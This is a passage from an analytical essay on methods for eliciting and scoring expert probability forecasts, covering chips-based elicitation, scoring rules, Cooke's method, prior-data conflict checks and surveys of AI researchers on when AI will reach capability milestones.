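Judging the experts by Beni alone would be a mistake. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that scoring only the cases where something extreme happened rewards exaggeration. An expert who gave every zone a 30% chance of 20 cases would look good on Beni, but would score worse over the 27 combinations (0.12) than someone who always answered 0% (0.07).

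Still, 0% was too low for a city with a history of Ebola and close links to an active zone. An expert who thought the chance was 1% would have had to report either 0% or 5%, because each chip was worth 5%. Leaving the bins empty would worsen her expected Brier score by only 0.01² = 0.0001, compared with 0.04² = 0.0016 for placing a chip.

The logarithmic score gives her the opposite incentive. If she reports 5%, her expected score is

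0.01 × ln 0.05 + 0.99 × ln 0.95 = −0.081,

which is slightly worse than the −0.056 she would expect from reporting 1%. If she reports 0%, it is minus infinity. With chips she cannot report exactly what she believes, so the best available answer depends on the score.

The mean logarithmic score is easier to interpret after taking its exponential, which, as *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* explains, is the geometric average of the probabilities that a forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave 90% to the actual outcome 26 times and 1% once has a geometric average of 76%. If the 1% were 0%, the average would be zero, however good the other 26 forecasts were. Munday and colleagues used the Brier score, under which the worst possible error scores 1 and adds 1/27, or about 0.04, to the average of 27 forecasts.

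Averaging across experts does not solve the problem, because their rounding errors can all go in the same direction. If all eight believe the probability is 2% and round down to 0%, the average is also 0%.

### Making room for small probabilities

The simplest remedy is to give each expert more chips. With 100 chips, each represents 1%, so the expert in the example could report what she believed, although someone who believed the probability was 0.3% would still leave the bins empty. But the February interview covered 11 zones, so she would have had to place 1,100 chips instead of 220, in an interview that Munday and colleagues already considered "quite taxing".

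An analyst can instead add a small floor to every bin after the interview. If p is the share of chips in a bin, n is the number of bins and ε is a small number, the adjusted probability is

q = (1 − ε)p + ε/n.

With ε = 0.05 and 25 bins, an empty bin gets 0.2%, and the 15 bins from 20 cases upwards get 3% in total. The logarithmic score for Beni crossing the threshold would then be ln 0.03 = −3.5 instead of minus infinity. Goma would get the same 3% as Beni, although the experts saw the two very differently. The analyst has to choose ε before the outcomes are known, and the choice of bins again affects the result. If the bins had stopped at 30 cases, only five of 15 would have been at 20 or more, and the floor would have given them 1.7% in total.

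Organizers of forecasting contests have often put the floor on the score instead. FluSight, an American influenza contest, replaced any logarithmic score below −10 with −10, and a West Nile virus contest did the same. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* points out that the score is then no longer proper. *AlphaBet* (2026) gives a counterexample with a floor equivalent to a probability of 0.1%. Someone who believes that an event has a 0.05% chance gets the same score for reporting 0.05% or 0% if it happens, and a slightly better score for 0% if it does not, so she should report 0% even though she does not believe it. A floor on the forecast avoids this because the scoring rule does not change.

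Fitting a curve would also give empty bins some probability, but the amount would depend on which curve the analyst chose. *Incorporating genuine prior information about between-study heterogeneity* (2017) recommends a gamma or log-normal.

It is probably better to ask about the tail separately. After the expert places her chips, the facilitator asks how likely 20 or more cases are and accepts answers such as 1 in 50 or 1 in 200. If she answers 2% and has no chips there, the analyst multiplies the rest of her distribution by 0.98, so each chip represents 4.9%. The forecasting site Metaculus has a similar feature. In *How many people will die due to Ebola infection* (2020), a question about a different Congolese outbreak, its users gave a 0.4% probability to more than 2,500 deaths, the range above the top of the scale, and the outcome was 55 deaths.

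This adds one short question per forecast, and the expert supplies the number. But people overestimate the probability of rare outcomes when they consider them one at a time, as they did with coin flips. Showing the expert how often quiet zones had reached 20 cases within a month would give her a starting point.

### Applying this to capability thresholds

The study shows that busy experts can use chips to answer fixed-date threshold questions month after month, and the results can be scored within weeks. If an AI panel forecast the length of software tasks in the same way, with bin edges at the lengths that matter to planners, one set of chips would give a probability for each threshold.

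The direction of the experts' errors may not carry over to AI forecasts. Ebola was declining, so people who adjusted too slowly expected too many cases, whereas people who adjust too slowly to growing AI capabilities will expect too little progress. Monthly case counts start again from zero, but an AI system that can finish an eight-hour task this month can normally still do so next month. Repeating an AI question therefore gives fewer new tests of forecasters than repeating an Ebola question.

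Even case counts can be ambiguous. WHO reported six new cases in Beni and two in Mandima for the week of 4 to 10 December, but Munday and colleagues count three in Beni and none in Mandima for the whole month. Counts can differ depending on whether cases are dated by first alert, confirmation or report. The four Mambasa cases that WHO dates to early January are probably the four that the study counts in December. If Mandima's two cases had counted, the experts' 72% forecast would have earned a Brier score of 0.08 instead of 0.52. A question about an AI threshold needs to name the data source and say which date counts, since a developer may measure a result months before publishing it, and others may take months more to confirm it.

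Chip size will probably cause the same problem in AI forecasts as it did in Beni. A planner may care a great deal about a 2% chance that AI systems reach a dangerous capability within a year, so the facilitator should ask about the top bins separately during the interview.

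## Feedback and test questions: the Five-Step studies and Cooke's method

People use "calibration feedback" to mean two things. A facilitator may show an expert the curve fitted to her chips, so that she can correct it if it misstates her beliefs, or show her how her past forecasts turned out, so that she can correct the beliefs themselves. An expert who is wrongly certain that AI will reach a threshold in 2028 will approve a narrow curve around 2028, and she will have no reason to widen it until she sees how some of her forecasts turned out.

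### Showing experts their own curve

Veen, Stoel and colleagues (2017), in *Proposal for a Five-Step Method to Elicit Expert Judgment*, built a procedure around showing experts the fitted curve. They doubted that anyone can specify a whole distribution reliably in one go, so they split the task:

1. The expert names a minimum and a maximum, then places chips on a grid on a screen.
2. The software fits a curve, which she accepts or corrects by moving chips. The software keeps only the mean of this curve.
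3. She gives a reasonable lower and upper bound for that mean.
4. The software fits a second curve to the mean and the bounds, and she accepts it or changes the bounds.
5. The analyst uses the second curve as a prior, or compares it with data.

The chips therefore set only the centre of the final distribution. Its width depends on the two bounds and on a weighting built into the software, which treats the expert's answers as 120 data points, with 100 copies of her mean and 10 of each bound. If each bound lies a distance d from the mean, the variance is 20d²/120 = d²/6 and the standard deviation is about 0.41d. A normal curve then has 98.6% of its probability between the bounds. With 20 copies of each bound, the figure would be about 94%. The expert never says how much probability she places between her "reasonable" bounds, so the only safeguard is that she looks at the curve before accepting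 it. Veen and colleagues concede that this step may be too simple and that others may prefer to ask for quantiles.

The researchers tried the method in three small studies. The first was a usability test in which nine university-educated adults each answered a sports question using two of four versions of the chip software. Some versions showed the curve only after 20 chips, while others required at least seven chips and redrew the curve after each one. Five of the seven people who tried both procedures preferred the redrawn curve, and the researchers adopted it. All nine said the final curve matched their beliefs, but three of them had not understood what the chips meant in at least one version, so their approval is weak evidence that the curves were right.

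In the second study, four experts at a staffing company used the chips to describe five business figures for the first quarter of 2016, such as turnover and hourly margin, including each figure's average and how much it varied across the company's business. Veen and colleagues compared the answers with the company's budgets and found them very similar, especially for turnover and margin. But a budget is also a forecast, and the experts may have known what was in it. In 15 of the 20 comparisons, the expert's distribution was narrower than the budget's.

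Only the third study used all the steps and compared the answers with what happened. Four directors at a large financial institution forecast the average turnover per professional for the same quarter. On the disguised scale used in publication, the actual average was 2.29 and the directors' forecasts were 2.15, 2.16, 1.97 and 2.35. Only the fourth director's forecast was within one of their own standard deviations of the outcome, and the third director's was off by nearly three. Veen and colleagues stress the fourth director's success, but four forecasts of one number are weak evidence about a method. None of the studies had a comparison group that placed chips without seeing a curve, so they cannot show that the feedback improved anything.

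### Stickers that the software could not read

A later Dutch project shows what can happen when experts don't get this feedback. In *Dealing with Imperfect Elicitation Results*, Schoot, Griffioen and Winter (2021) describe interviews with 36 deans, heads of department and other senior academics. The interviewer asked them what percentage of the PhD candidates in their faculty would try to publish a paper in each of three situations: a colleague had probably made up the data, had removed outliers to get a significant result, or wanted to split one paper into three. For each situation, the academics placed 20 stickers on a line from 0% to 100%.

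The researchers could use 102 of the 108 sticker patterns, but only 23 of those could go into the fitting software as they were. Some academics were short of time, and some had hands too large for the stickers. The researchers repaired the other 79 by rule:

- If someone had written percentages that disagreed with the printed line, they rescaled the line to match the writing.
- If a pattern had gaps, they added stickers halfway between the neighbouring piles.
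- If the stickers formed an untidy cloud, they measured the height of the highest sticker at each point.
- If a lone sticker sat far from the rest, they spread its 5% thinly over a wider interval.
- If all 20 stickers were on 0%, which the software would not accept, they put 99% of the probability between 0% and 0.1% and the rest between 0.1% and 0.2%.

They discarded the other six patterns. Three came from an academic who had misread the line each time, one was unintelligible, one had two peaks, and one gave a curve that looked nothing like the stickers.

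These rules are sensible, but filling a gap can erase a real belief that the middle values are unlikely. The researchers judged whether each curve matched the stickers, although only the academics knew what they had meant. Schoot and colleagues recommend software that shows the curve immediately, but note that many of the academics enjoyed the stickers and already had too many tasks at a computer.

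Feedback about what the stickers meant did not correct mistaken beliefs. Eight academics put all their stickers on 0% for the made-up data and kept them there after the interviewer explained what that implied. When the team asked 440 PhD candidates, 5.9% of those who answered said they would try to publish it.

### Learning from outcomes

Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff tested intensive outcome feedback in *Training for Calibration* (1980). Participants made 200 probability assessments in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback on their calibration after each session. They improved considerably, but almost entirely after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions showed the same pattern. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others, so practice on general-knowledge questions may do little to improve AI forecasts.

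The best evidence on training for real forecasts comes from a tournament that the American intelligence community sponsored from 2011. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) compared forecasters who took a course lasting less than an hour with others who did not. The course taught habits such as looking for base rates (how often similar events have happened before). In each of four years, the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better, so someone who would otherwise average 0.20 would score about 0.18 or 0.19. The Brier score rewards sharpness as well as calibration, so some of this gain may not reflect better calibration. Practice also helped, largely independently of the training.

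Neither experiment measured how quickly outcomes must arrive for forecasters to learn from them. The tournament's questions usually resolved within a year, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants saw 200 results at once. A panel that forecasts only the arrival dates of distant AI thresholds might never see that many. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained. Economists get a new inflation figure every month, which would be often enough to learn from, but few of those in the European survey check their probability distributions. An AI panel could take the training immediately because the training does not depend on outcomes. For outcome feedback, the panel would need dozens of questions that resolve within weeks or months.

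### Cooke's method

Test questions with known answers can also show which experts to trust. Roger Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions. These questions come from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers, or will learn them during the study, but the experts do not know them.

For each seed question, the expert gives her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. These divide the possible values into four intervals, to which she has assigned probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Over N questions, let sᵢ be the share of answers that fall in interval i, and let pᵢ be the probability she assigned to it. The statistic is

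X = 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

where an empty interval adds nothing. X is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly, and it grows as they move apart. If she is calibrated and the questions are independent, X roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Her calibration score C is the probability that a calibrated expert would get a value of X at least this large by chance.

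Suppose two experts answer 20 seed questions.

| Where the true answer fell | Expected | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 5th percentile to median | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| Median to 95th percentile | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| X | | 0.22 | 9.30 |
| Calibration score C | | 0.97 | 0.026 |

Expert B's 90% ranges missed the answer seven times in 20, so they contained it only 65% of the time. The method multiplies C by an information score, which is higher for distributions that are more concentrated than an even spread over the whole range. If B's narrower ranges have an information score of 1.8 and A's have 1.2, the products are 0.046 for B and 1.17 for A, so B gets 4% of the weight and A gets 96%. The analyst can also set a cutoff for C, below which an expert gets no weight.

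One question can change these weights a lot. If one of the four answers above B's 95th percentile had fallen just below it, C would have been 0.10 and B's weight would have been 14%. The score also depends on the number of questions. An expert whose 90% ranges miss three times in ten, in the same proportions throughout, scores about 0.31 after 10 questions, 0.07 after 20 and 0.003 after 40. Ten questions are therefore too few to reveal even serious overprecision.

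Cooke's method also works with chips. With 20 chips, the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are the points with 1, 10 and 19 chips to their left, though the analyst usually has to estimate where they fall within a bin. Sorting an expert's probability integral transforms into four groups gives the same counts.

### Do better scorers deserve more weight?

Critics of Cooke's method argue that lasting differences in skill between experts are too hard to measure, so the weights mostly reward luck. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues argue in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that past performance can be a useful guide, though they accept that equal weights often do well. Their own data show how limited an expert's record can be. In the intelligence tournament, 150 people answered at least one of 155 questions over four years, but nobody answered more than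 96 and only eight people returned every year.

A fair test of performance weights has to use questions that were not used to set them. Otherwise, experts who happened to do well on those questions get more weight, which inflates the weighted forecast's score. Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, reanalysed 33 professional studies. When they tested the weights on the same seed questions used to set them, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33. When they set the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest, performance weights won in 26 of the 33 on a measure that multiplies calibration by information.

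That total hides a trade-off on the held-out questions, where the equally weighted groups were better calibrated but the performance-weighted groups were about twice as informative. This is expected because disagreement widens a linear pool. A planner mainly worried about being surprised by an early AI threshold could reasonably prefer equal weights, while one who cannot act on a 20-year range has more reason to use seed questions.

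Organizers also have to decide whether to let the experts talk to each other. Hanea and colleagues report that the dependence between members' answers was effectively the same before and after discussion, although some worry that discussion makes a group's errors more alike, which would make averaging less useful.

### Checking a prior against data

Once data arrive, an analyst can ask whether they are surprising given what an expert said. If they are, statisticians call it a prior-data conflict. A prior predictive check starts by working out which results the expert's prior implies. It then calculates the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Penn (2026), in *bayprior*, a software package that combines the roulette method with such checks, gives a simple version:

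z = (m − μ)/√(σ² + s²), p = 2[1 − Φ(|z|)].

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, m is the observed value and s is its standard error. In Penn's example, an expert expects 35% of patients to respond to a drug, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and 18 of 40 patients (45%) respond. The standard error is 7.9 points, so z = 10/√(10² + 7.9²) = 0.79 and p = 0.43. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 signals a conflict between the prior and the data, so this result is unsurprising.

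The Dutch team checked the academics' sticker distributions against the PhD candidates' answers in this way and reported the results in *The Use of Questionable Research Practices to Survive in Academia* (2021).

| Situation | Academics | No conflict | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up data | 34 | 20 | 9 | 5 |
| Removed outliers | 35 | 15 | 6 | 14 |
| Paper split into three | 33 | 11 | 5 | 17 |

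If the academics had been calibrated, about 5% of their distributions would have conflicted with the data. Instead, 56 of 102 (55%) did. These are far from 56 independent failures, because all the forecasts concern just three percentages. Even so, the chips method and the experts together performed badly on a subject close to the experts' daily work.

*Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) proposes a different check. The analyst updates the expert's prior with the data, measures how far the updated beliefs diverge from the prior, and compares this divergence with those produced by data simulated from the prior. Lek and Van De Schoot (2019), in *How the Choice of Distance Measure Influences the Detection of Prior-Data Conflict*, give an example in which the divergence is 0.43 and 30% of the simulated divergences are larger, so there is no conflict. They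 warn that a bad prior can pass this check if the sample is small.

The Data Agreement Criterion (DAC) compares the expert with someone who knew almost nothing beforehand. It needs three distributions:

- f is the expert's prior.
- b is a benchmark prior that is deliberately vague, such as an even spread over all possible values.
- g is the posterior that results from updating b with the data. Because b is so vague, g reflects almost nothing but the data.

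The criterion is a ratio of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, the measure that Leemann and colleagues used to compare chips with other formats:

DAC = D(g‖f)/D(g‖b).

A value above 1 signals a conflict, because the expert's prior is then a worse approximation to g than the vague benchmark is. For two normal curves, the divergence is

D(g‖f) = ln(σ_f/σ_g) + [σ_g² + (μ_g − μ_f)²]/(2σ_f²) − 1/2.

*Using the Data Agreement Criterion to Rank Experts' Beliefs* (Veen, Stoel and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which g has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the expert's prior has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, and the benchmark has mean 0 and standard deviation 30. The divergence from g is 0.125 for the expert's prior and 2.902 for the benchmark, so the DAC is 0.125/2.902 = 0.043 and there is no conflict.

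They then applied the criterion to the four directors from the Five-Step study. The table gives the scores from *Correction* (Veen, Stoel and colleagues, 2019), which fixed a coding error elsewhere in the analysis. The last column gives the results of Penn's formula for the same forecasts, with the data at 2.29 and a standard error of 0.10.

| Director | Forecast | Standard deviation | DAC | Predictive p-value |
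|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.15 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.07 | 1.12 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.97 | 0.11 | 2.26 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 2.35 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.69 |

Directors 1 and 2 made almost the same forecast, but Director 2 was more certain, and the DAC classifies Director 2's forecast as in conflict with the data. The predictive check gives the two directors nearly the same result. Veen and colleagues prefer the DAC for ranking experts because it penalizes overconfidence more heavily.

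However, whether a director counts as in conflict depends on the benchmark. These scores use an even spread from 0 to 5. With an even spread from −10 to 10, Director 2 is no longer in conflict, and with the vaguest benchmark the researchers tried, neither is Director 3. The ranking stays the same, so the analyst can say who did best but can't say with any confidence who did badly.

The DAC can also penalise an accurate expert. Lek and Van De Schoot point out that it can signal a conflict when the prior is centred in the right place but is much narrower than g. A director who had forecast 2.29 with a standard deviation of 0.01 would have scored about 18, far worse than Director 3. The researchers had the turnover of every professional, so they knew the average, and this director would have been right. The predictive check would have given a p-value of 1.

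Lek and Van De Schoot write that a conflict can come from an unlucky sample, a bad prior or both, and the calculation does not distinguish between these causes. The Dutch project shows that poor measurement can also cause one. At first, 48.8% of the PhD candidates said they would publish after a colleague had removed outliers, but many had added that they would do so only if the paper described the removal. When the researchers changed those answers to "no", the figure fell to 12.5%. A dean who had put all 20 stickers near 45% would have looked well informed before the recoding and badly wrong after it. The candidates may also have understated what they would do, since few people like to admit to fraud, even in a hypothetical case. An analyst who finds a conflict therefore has to check how the data were collected and coded, as well as the expert's reasons.

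### Seed questions for AI

AI risk modelling already uses structured elicitation, though not with chips. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) break a risk such as an AI-assisted cyberattack into steps and ask experts to estimate each one. A typical question asks how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if it had access to an AI model that can do a particular benchmark task but nothing harder. The experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. Following the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), they answer alone, discuss their answers, then answer again. One risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

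The experts also receive forecasting advice and simple calibration exercises, and superforecasters question their reasoning during the discussion. The final simulation samples the experts uniformly, which amounts to a linear pool with equal weights, whereas Cooke's method weights experts by their performance.

Murray and colleagues also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice bad estimates. They gave a cybersecurity specialist 12 probability estimates, having secretly falsified three of them and their rationales. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, and a falsified estimate is probably easier to spot than one that is slightly too confident.

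Little of this has been tested against real outcomes. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) call calibration against ground truth "a key unresolved challenge" for language models that stand in for human experts. They add that groups of human experts disagree so much that the human baseline is uncertain too. The catastrophes that risk models describe have not happened, so forecasts of them cannot yet be scored. The workshop's participants suggested checking parts of a risk model instead, for instance against controlled experiments.

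The same experiments could supply seed questions. An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with AI than without it. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before the results of such studies come out, and a facilitator could ask each expert for a full probability distribution for each result.

Other seed questions could resolve within a single session. An analyst could run a current AI model on an unpublished set of tasks beforehand, then ask the experts to estimate its score. Experts could also use descriptions of hacking competition problems to estimate the fastest team's recorded time on each one, a task on which Murray and colleagues' group has already tested language models. The years in which AI passed famous milestones would make poor seeds, because many researchers remember them.

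The seeds should cover different kinds of task and different AI models. If all 20 concern one new model and that model turns out unexpectedly strong, most of the correct answers will fall in the upper tails of everyone's distributions. The chi-square test would count one surprise as 20, and even a calibrated expert could fail. Seeds also go out of date quickly. Once the leading models get nearly every task in a benchmark right, a question about the next model's score no longer separates good forecasters from bad ones.

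Time horizon is a harder problem. The American economists were slightly too uncertain when they forecast less than a year ahead and too certain one to two years ahead. If AI researchers behave similarly, feedback from seed questions that resolve quickly could lead them to narrow their distributions, even though their forecasts of distant thresholds need to be wider. A panel could reduce this risk by including questions that resolve after one or two years and keeping separate calibration records for each horizon. It would have to start collecting those forecasts well before it needed the weights.

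## Surveys of AI researchers on milestone dates, 2016 to 2026

The largest collections of AI researchers' forecasts come from surveys that used no facilitator or chips. Each researcher gave three numbers for a milestone, and analysts fitted a curve to them. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran such surveys with collaborators in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler et al., 2022) describes a 2019 survey of a similar group and a follow-up with the people who had answered in 2016.

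All four surveys went to researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another was when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The last two columns of the table show when the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance of each milestone.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | All tasks | All occupations |
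|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2019 | 524 | 20% | 2060 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

Only 296 of the replies to the 2019 survey contained usable forecasts, and most of those respondents answered about an easier threshold than "every task". The 2023 survey was larger than the 2022 survey because it covered six publication venues instead of two. Researchers from the four new venues held similar opinions to the rest, so adding them does not explain why the main forecast moved 13 years earlier in the roughly 14 months between those surveys, a period in which ChatGPT came out.

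### From three numbers to a curve

The researchers asked each respondent for the three numbers in one of two formats. In the fixed-years format, respondents gave the probability that AI would reach the milestone within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In the fixed-probabilities format, a version of the quantile method, they gave the number of years until that probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

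Besides the two main questions, the 2023 survey covered 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry. Each respondent forecast four of them, so each task received about 250 forecasts.

The analysts fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers:

F(t) = [1/(Γ(k)θᵏ)] ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx.

F(t) is the probability that the milestone arrives within t years, and Γ is the gamma function, which makes the curve level off at 100%. k sets how the milestone's chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't arrived yet, changes over time. If k is 1, the chance stays constant, and if k is above 1, it starts low and rises. θ sets how many years the curve is spread over.

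If a respondent gives a 20% chance within 10 years, 40% within 20 and 70% within 50, the least-squares gamma fit has k ≈ 1.02 and θ ≈ 40 years. A log-normal curve with a ≈ 3.29 and b ≈ 1.18 passes almost exactly through all three points.

| Within | Respondent | Gamma | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | not asked | 4.6% | 1.4% |
| 10 years | 20% | 21.3% | 20.0% |
| 20 years | 40% | 38.4% | 40.0% |
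| 50 years | 70% | 70.5% | 70.0% |
| 100 years | not asked | 91.5% | 86.7% |
| 200 years | not asked | 99.3% | 95.6% |

Both curves stay within two percentage points of her answers, and few people could defend their probabilities to that precision. But the gamma curve gives the next two years more than three times as much probability as the log-normal, and it leaves only 0.7% for the time after 200 years, compared with the log-normal's 4.4%. A government worried about a very early arrival would be relying on the analyst's choice of curve, because the respondent gave no probability for the next two years. The fixed-probabilities format is somewhat better here, since it includes the date by which the respondent thinks arrival is 10% likely.

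Like the two curves in the first example, a gamma curve gives no probability to the milestone never being reached. Zhang and colleagues think this is partly why their combined curve is so steep, and they advise caution in interpreting its far end.

The analysts then combine the curves. Grace and colleagues average everyone's probabilities for each date, which is a linear pool with equal weights. Zhang and colleagues take the median k and the median θ across respondents and draw a single curve from them. Their curve is steeper because it resembles one typical person's forecast, while the width of a linear pool includes the disagreement between people. The choice of method makes little difference to the date when the probability reaches 50%, which for the 2016 answers is 2061 by the first method and 2058 by the second. It makes more difference to the tails. Adamczewski (2024) points out in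 *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging depend on judgement calls.

### Fixed years or fixed probabilities

The two formats gave very different dates in 2023. For machines that can do every task, the combined forecast reached 50% after 34 years among people who received fixed years, but after 17 years among those who received fixed probabilities. Respondents received their format at random, so the difference comes from the format rather than from who answered. The same effect appeared in 2016 and 2022. In the 2019 survey, forecasts in the fixed-probabilities format were 57% shorter than those in the fixed-years format.

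The published date of 2047 therefore combines the answers of two groups whose dates differed by 17 years, more than the 13 years by which the forecast moved between 2022 and 2023. That move was still real, because even the fixed-years group in 2023 gave an earlier date than the 2022 respondents gave across both formats.

Partition dependence does not seem to explain the gap. The dates 10, 20 and 50 years ahead divide the future into four periods, and equal shares would put 25% in each. The probability would then reach 50% after 20 years, so a pull towards equal shares should move the forecast closer to 20 years, not out to 34. If people instead treat each date as a separate yes-or-no question, the pull is towards 50% at every date, which would flatten their curves without changing where they cross 50%. Perhaps people who have to name a date imagine one plausible route to the milestone and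 overlook the delays, as people do when they plan projects. The surveys did not test this. It is also too early to tell which format is more accurate for the main question, because the milestone has not been reached.

A roulette question about dates is a fixed-years question, because the facilitator chooses the dates and the expert supplies the probabilities. The effect found in the surveys should therefore make chip forecasts later than quantile forecasts from the same people. But the bins also influence the forecasts, and may make them earlier.

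A rough calculation with the eight bins from the first example, seven for the years 2027 to 2033 and one for everything later, gives an idea of the sizes. If the yearly chance of arrival is constant, a forecast that reaches 50% after 17 years gives a 25% chance of arrival in the first seven years. One that reaches 50% after 34 years gives 13%. So the switch to fixed years would roughly halve the probability of an early arrival. Seven of the eight bins are early, however, and with a weight of 0.3 on equal shares the 13% becomes

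0.3 × 7/8 + 0.7 × 0.13 ≈ 0.35.

With this layout, the effect of the bins would more than cancel the format effect, so the chip forecast would be earlier than the quantile forecast. With one early bin and seven late ones, both effects would push the forecast later. No fixed correction in years would therefore suit all chip forecasts. An organizer could measure the combined effect by giving chips to a random half of a panel and asking the other half for quartiles.

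### Every task and every occupation

The gap between the answers to the two main questions is even larger. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but did not reach 50% for every occupation until 2116, 69 years later. The gap was 75 years in the 2016 survey and 104 years in the 2022 survey.

These dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. The chance that all occupations are automatable by a given year should therefore be at least as high as the chance for all tasks. But respondents gave a 10% chance for all tasks by 2027, and the same chance for all occupations only by 2037.

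Grace and colleagues don't know why the two dates are 69 years apart, but they point to two differences in the questions. Only the tasks question included an assumption that science would continue without major disruption. That should make its date somewhat earlier, though people would have to expect a great deal of disruption for it to explain the whole gap. The other difference is that people who got the occupations question had just forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case first is likely to lead people to give a later date for all occupations.

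Some people may also think of occupations as existing jobs, and so forecast when employers will replace workers, although the survey's instructions say "Think feasibility, not adoption." *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, misdescribes the occupations question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Language models drafted most of that report, and the researchers who checked it did not correct the error.

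Respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Projecting that rate forward gave a median of 19 more years, which is close to the 24 years for all tasks and far below the 93 years for all occupations. The projection does not account for the acceleration that most respondents had noticed.

Changing the definition had less effect in 2019. Zhang and colleagues asked newly contacted researchers about machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is much easier than doing every task, yet the forecast was 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 answers analysed in the same way. Respondents may have paid little attention to the definition, or opinion may have become more cautious between the surveys, hiding the effect of the easier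 wording. The answers of 49 people who took part both times and got the original wording in 2019 give some support to the second explanation. Their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people the change was not statistically significant.

### What chips would change

Chips would prevent contradictory answers. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues had to discard 12 sets of forecasts, from about 4% of the people who answered the forecasting questions, because the probability of arrival did not rise as the dates got later. These AI researchers, who had only three numbers to give, contradicted themselves far less often than the people who stated fractiles in the numbered-ball experiment.

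A bigger loss in 2019 came from the 214 people, 41% of everyone who replied, who answered none of the forecasting questions. A technical error had left some questions out of part of the survey, which may explain some of these cases. Still, placing chips takes more effort than giving three numbers, and a longer task could lose more respondents than it saves.

The roulette method would have helped the invented respondent more. By placing chips in a bin for the next two years, she could have shown whether 4.6% or 1.4% was closer to her view, at least to the nearest 5%. Several bins beyond 50 years would have let her describe the late tail in the same way, and a "never" bin would have removed the need to assume that every milestone will be reached.

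A facilitator could also show an expert her histograms for tasks and occupations side by side. If the one for occupations were 70 years later, the facilitator could ask what kind of occupation would remain when machines could do every task. The expert might then move her chips or explain a difference that the survey's designers had not considered. This help comes from the conversation, though, and would work just as well with quartiles. Fifteen-minute sessions with 2,778 researchers would also take almost 700 hours for a single milestone.

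The roulette method would not fix other weaknesses of these surveys. AI researchers know the technology, but as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, they are not experts in forecasting and may know little about the economic and political forces that affect progress. They also rarely find out how their long-range forecasts turned out, so they have little chance to learn from them.

The results also depend on who replies. In 2019, respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia, and their publications were cited less. Zhang and colleagues saw no worrying level of bias overall, and in 2023 most groups replied at similar rates. But in one analysis of the 2019 answers, people with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave forecasts 49% shorter than people with undergraduate degrees from North America. A survey that attracted more of one group would therefore get a different date,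 whatever format it used.

### Which milestones have arrived

Enough time has passed to check some of the narrower forecasts. The table lists nine of the best-known ones, with the year in which the combined forecast reached a 50% probability.

| Milestone | Survey | 50% date | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate text as well as a fluent amateur | 2016 | 2024 | Arrived early |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2016 | 2026 | Arrived early |
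| Build a payment-processing website | 2023 | 2028 or before | Arrived before 2028 |
| Fine-tune a language model unaided | 2023 | 2028 or before | Arrived before 2028 |
| Write a song that passes for a star's own | 2023 | 2033 or before | Depends on the wording |
| Fold laundry | 2023 | 2033 or before | Depends on the wording |
| Write a bestselling novel | 2019 | 2034 | Depends on the wording |
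| Prove publishable theorems | 2023 | after 2033 | Depends on the wording |
| Write a machine-learning paper | 2023 | after 2033 | Not settled by tests so far |

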